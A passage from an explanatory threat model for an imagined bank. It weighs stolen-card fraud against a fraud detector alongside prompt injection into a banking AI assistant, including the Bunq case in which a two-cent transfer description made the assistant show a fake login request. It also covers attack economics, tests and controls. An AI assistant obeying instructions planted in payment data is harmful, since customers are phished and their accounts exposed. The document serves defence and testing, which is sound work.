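Suppose the criminal buys 1,000 cards at $10 each and tries one purchase on each. If every purchase is for $200 and the detector stops 95% of them, 50 go through and bring in $10,000, which only covers the cost of the cards. The criminal then tries purchases of $80, and the detector stops only 80% of those. This time 200 go through and bring in $16,000, so the criminal makes a $6,000 profit without needing to know anything about the model.

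At $80 a purchase, the profit disappears when the detector stops 87.5%, because the remaining 125 purchases bring in exactly $10,000. The bank adopts this figure as its pass mark. In general, if a card costs *c* and a purchase is worth *v*, the criminal breaks even when the detection rate is

1 − *c*/*v*

| Size of purchase | Detection rate at which the profit disappears |
|---|---|
| $20 | 50% |
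| $50 | 80% |
| $80 | 87.5% |
| $200 | 95% |
| $400 | 97.5% |

A detector can therefore afford to miss more small purchases than large ones, but this one misses too many at $80.

Two simplifications in the calculation push the pass mark in opposite directions. The break-even rate rises to 88.9% if the criminal keeps using each card until the detector stops a purchase, and falls to about 79% if the criminal has to resell the goods at 60% of their price. The team keeps 87.5%, which is between the two.

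The invented prices are close to real ones. NordVPN's *Up for grabs* gives average asking prices in May 2025 of $11.51 for a US card and about $8 for cards from most European countries. Payments Industry Intelligence's *Stolen payment cards become a low-cost commodity* reports that later NordVPN research found a median of roughly £9 for UK cards.

Small purchases are also realistic. The average fraudulent card payment in the European Economic Area was €76 in 2024, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB). They suggest that criminals may keep amounts low to avoid detection or extra identity checks. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) shows that the average loss per case of remote card fraud fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while the number of cases more than doubled.

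The detection rates are harder to check. UK Finance reports that in 2025 its members prevented £1.33 billion of card fraud and lost £594.9 million, so they stopped about 69% by value. That is lower than either of the imagined bank's rates, but it measures the share of money rather than of purchases, and it includes fraud using physically stolen cards.

### A two-cent transfer

Anyone who can send a customer money can also send text to the assistant. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a flaw of this kind that the security company Blue41 found at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent a transfer of €0.02 with a description that the assistant could mistake for an instruction. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and displayed a fake request to log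 in again.

The message appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention the customer's real transactions, so it was more convincing than an ordinary phishing email. Bunq already had filters against hostile text, but they missed this description because it looked harmless on its own. Blue41 and Bunq later confirmed that the fixes worked.

This was a controlled demonstration, and the account comes from the firm involved, which sells monitoring for AI assistants and so benefits from the conclusion that filters aren't enough. However, Positive Security independently found a similar flaw. Its *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes an unnamed bank's assistant that read hostile text from one-cent transfers and from an uploaded invoice. Combined with an ordinary web flaw, the text could let an outsider take over the customer's banking session. In the transfer demonstration, the researchers repeated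 some of the instructions in the customer's question, so that version was not fully automatic.

The bank fixed the flaw within two days of the report. It had at first misjudged a trust boundary and classified the flaw as affecting only the user who typed the text. That would have been correct if only customers could send text to the assistant.

Suppose an attacker sends two cents to each of 10,000 customers of the imagined bank, which costs $200, and spends another $4,800 on a list of account numbers, accounts to send from, and the time to write the text. The list could come from a data breach. In January 2026, an intruder got into France's national register of bank accounts and could view names and account numbers for 1.2 million accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Data on 1.2 million French bank accounts accessed in registry breach* (2026).

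| Stage | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customers ask the assistant about recent transactions | 5% of 10,000 | 500 customers |
| The fake request appears | 20% of answers | 100 customers |
| Customers enter their details | 10% | 10 customers |
| The attacker tries to empty the accounts | $2,000 each | $20,000 |
| The bank's other checks stop some transfers | 70% by value | $6,000 stolen |

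The last two assumptions are based on British data. UK Finance reports that banks stopped 70% of attempted remote banking fraud by value in 2025, and its totals for mobile banking give an average loss of about £1,740 per case.

The attacker makes a profit of $1,000, which is hardly worth the risk. But most of the cost is fixed, so an attack on 100,000 customers would cost $6,800 and bring in $60,000. Each extra transfer costs two cents and earns 60 cents on average, so extra transfers remain profitable as long as the fake request appears in at least about one answer in 150.

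The percentages are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values. If 1% of customers entered their details instead of 10%, extra transfers would still be profitable as long as the request appeared in more than one answer in 15.

### Ranking the threats

The bank expects criminals to buy about 20 batches of 1,000 of its customers' cards each year. It is much less sure how often someone will attack the assistant. Neither Blue41 nor Positive Security reports a criminal using the method. The closest evidence is two web campaigns against AI agents that Zscaler described. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) mentions financial losses from them, but an AI wrote that summary, and the only payments in the press coverage were in Zscaler's own tests. The team therefore uses a wide range, from one campaign in ten years to four a year.

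| Threat | Times a year | Loss each time | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small purchases on stolen cards | 20 | $16,000 | $320,000 |
| Hostile text sent to 100,000 customers | 0.1 to 4 | $60,000 | $6,000 to $240,000 |
| Copying the detector | 0.05 | $50,000 | $2,500 |

The ranking is the same at both ends of the range, so the team can start work without a better estimate. The loss estimates leave out customers who close their accounts after a scandal. If including them raised the cost of a campaign above $80,000, attacks on the assistant could rank first.

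### The threat the bank doesn't test

To copy the detector, a criminal would train a substitute on the bank's answers to thousands of purchases, then use the substitute to find profitable purchases without risking more cards.

The detector's answers are hard to interpret, which is a bigger obstacle than the price of the cards because successful purchases help pay for the others. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) points out that the detector treats each card differently because of its history, so the same purchase can succeed on one card and fail on another. Approval is also ambiguous, since investigators may block the card later. Meanwhile, the criminal can already profit by spending $80 at a time.

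The team's entry reads: "We did not test copying the model because it takes thousands of cards, gives unclear answers and offers criminals little that smaller purchases don't. We will review this decision if criminals start to adjust their purchases within days of a model update."

A reasonable objection to this entry is that a criminal can learn from the detector without copying it. Lunghi and colleagues built FRAUD-RLA, a program that uses reinforcement learning to try different purchases and favour the kinds that succeed. It makes money while it learns, and it worked against two detection systems in tests on three datasets. The bank accounts for this by letting its tester adapt during the stolen-card test.

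### The two tests

To test the detector, the tester gets 1,000 test cards with invented owners and realistic purchase histories. Cards with no history would give misleading results, because the detector would have nothing to compare the purchases with. The tester doesn't see the detector's weights, but can change the purchase amount, shop and time after each result. The detector passes if the tester obtains less than $10,000 in total.

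If the tester makes only $80 purchases, the detector passes if fewer than 125 succeed. A weak detector could meet that limit by luck, so the team lowers it to 107. A detector that blocks exactly 87.5% of such purchases on average would let through 107 or fewer only about one time in 20. In the first test, 200 purchases go through, so the detector fails.

To test the assistant, the tester sends transfers to a test customer and reads the assistant's answers. This is realistic because an attacker can open an account at the bank and practise on it for two cents a try, with no victim to report the attempts. The tester knows how the filters work and has two days. The assistant fails if the customer's screen shows a link, a telephone number or a request for login details that came from a payment description.

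No attack may succeed in the test, because the attack is profitable even at very low success rates. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 150, the tester would need about 450 failed attempts in a row, and a cleverer attacker might still succeed. The team therefore also tests the program that checks the assistant's answers. It sends that program 1,000 answers that already contain forbidden links or requests, and the program must stop every one from reaching the screen.

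Automated tools can help, but their failure to find a successful attack is weak evidence that a system is secure. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four such tools on 46 attack scenarios in ten agent applications. For each scenario, they specified the starting conditions, the security rule, the attacker's goal and what the attacker could access. A separate program then checked the application's records to see whether the attack had worked, because a tool can wrongly report success.

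The tools succeeded in 21% to 25% of runs overall, but in none of the 24 runs against a banking assistant, which covered two scenarios. Zhou and colleagues warn that such a result doesn't show an application is secure. The tools had only one chance to plant text in each run that used outside content, whereas an attacker with an account can try hundreds of times. The runs against the banking assistant took between 24 and 79 seconds on average, depending on the tool, so the bank can repeat them after every update, though it shouldn't use them as its only test.

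### Controls for the detector and the assistant

Refusing more purchases would let the detector stop more fraud, but it would also affect many honest customers. About 0.068% of remote card payments in the European Economic Area were fraudulent in 2024, according to the EBA and ECB. At that rate, a million payments include 680 frauds. Raising detection from 80% to 87.5% would stop 51 more of them and save about $4,000 at $80 each. If the stricter setting also refused an extra 1% of honest payments, it would block nearly 10,000, or almost 200 for each additional fraud it stopped.

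The bank instead asks for a one-time code sent to the customer's phone whenever someone uses a card on an unfamiliar device. The criminal now has to trick each cardholder into revealing a code, which UK Finance reports that criminals often do. If one customer in five gave up the code, 40 of the 200 purchases would still succeed and bring in $3,200, far less than the $10,000 the cards cost. The detector and the code together would stop 96% of purchases and pass the test.

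The code doesn't help if a shop can take payment without it. The EBA and ECB found that, compared with domestic payments, fraud rates for card payments were about 17 times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area. Checks like the code may not be compulsory there, so the tester should try foreign shops as well.

The bank chooses two controls for the assistant. First, it withholds payment descriptions from the assistant unless the customer asks about a particular payment. This removes most of the attacker's access, but the assistant can no longer use descriptions to sort a month's spending into categories. Second, the bank adds a program outside the model that deletes links, telephone numbers and requests for login details from every answer. This limits the harm when hostile text gets through.

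Both controls follow recommendations by Blue41, which also advises banks to treat retrieved data as untrusted and to monitor what assistants do. Blue41 sells this monitoring, which could catch attacks that the other controls miss. But this bank's assistant can't move money, so the team buys the two cheaper controls first and repeats the test.

### If the detector's weights leaked

Suppose an employee leaves and publishes the detector's weights. Criminals could then test millions of made-up purchases against it on their own computers before using any card.

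In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues attacked several fraud detectors using data from a real bank. Between 60% and 100% of the fraudulent transactions got through, depending on the detector. Partial knowledge of the detector helped the attackers very little, but full knowledge helped significantly. The researchers suggest a bank intern as an example of someone who might have full knowledge.

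Their results don't apply directly to this bank, because they studied online bank transfers and assumed that the attacker had seen at least a month of each victim's transactions. A criminal with only the model's weights and a stolen card number would still have to guess the card's transaction history.

Suppose the leak nevertheless lets criminals find purchases of $150 that the detector stops only 80% of the time. A batch of 1,000 cards would then bring in $30,000 without the one-time code. The following lines of the threat model change:

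- The criminal's knowledge of the detector changes from almost none to nearly complete, apart from the cards' histories.
- The pass mark rises to 93.3%, the break-even rate for $150 purchases, and the tester now gets the weights.
- The entry on copying the detector no longer matters, because criminals already have the original.
- The bank plans to retrain the detector and restrict access to the new weights.

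The one-time code still works because it doesn't depend on the detector's score. If one customer in five gives up the code, 40 purchases of $150 bring in $6,000, which is still less than the cards cost. The entry for the assistant doesn't change.

### When to reopen the document

A new tool permission or data source can make an old threat much worse. Bunq's assistant gained both in one upgrade, according to Silicon Canals' *Amsterdam’s bunq announces upgrades to its AI-assistant Finn*. Customers could upload receipts and documents, and the assistant could fill in the invoice details and set up payments.

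If the imagined bank let its assistant make payments without asking the customer to confirm them, the attacker would no longer need anyone to enter login details. Each two-cent transfer would then earn the attacker $6 on average instead of 60 cents. If the assistant could read uploaded invoices, anyone who could send a customer an invoice would join the list of attackers.

The detector's pass mark also depends on the price of stolen cards. If the price fell to $6, the detector would have to stop 92.5% of $80 purchases, while at $16 the original rate of 80% would be enough. NordVPN found that prices at least doubled between 2023 and 2025 in most of the countries it studied, so someone on the fraud team should check them every few months.

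The profit calculation may not apply to an attacker with a different motive. Someone who wants to embarrass the bank can send two cents to their own account and publish a screenshot of the assistant's answer. A political group that wants to cause a panic could try to make the assistant tell customers that the bank is about to fail. That message needs no link, so the program that checks answers might let it through. Removing payment descriptions would be the more important control against that group.

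The document assigns each of these events to a named person who must report it. Engineers can't release a new permission or connect a new data source until the team has revised the affected lines and repeated the tests.

### The finished threat model

| | Small purchases on stolen cards | Hostile text in transfers | Copying the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | The bank's money | Customers' money and their trust in the app | The detector's weights |
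| Boundary | Purchase request to the detector | Payment description to the assistant | Purchase request to the detector |
| Attacker | Criminal with 1,000 stolen cards | Anyone who can send a transfer | Criminal with thousands of stolen cards |
| Motive | $6,000 profit per batch | About $53,000 profit from 100,000 customers | Larger profits from later fraud |
| Knowledge and access | Chooses the amount and shop; doesn't know the weights or the card's history | Writes the description; can practise on their own account | Sees approvals and refusals |
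| Expected yearly loss | $320,000 | $6,000 to $240,000 | $2,500 |
| Test | 1,000 purchases by a tester who adapts | Two days of transfers to a test customer; 1,000 forbidden answers sent to the checking program | None: unclear answers and little extra gain |
| Pass mark | Less than $10,000 obtained, or at most 107 purchases of $80 | No forbidden link, number or request on the screen | None |
| Controls | One-time code on unfamiliar devices | Remove descriptions; check answers outside the model | Restricted access to the weights |
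| Remaining risk | Customers reveal codes; some foreign shops don't ask for them | False statements without links | Accepted |
| Reopen if | Card prices fall or the weights leak | The assistant gains a permission or data source, or an attacker no longer wants money | Criminals adjust within days of a model update |
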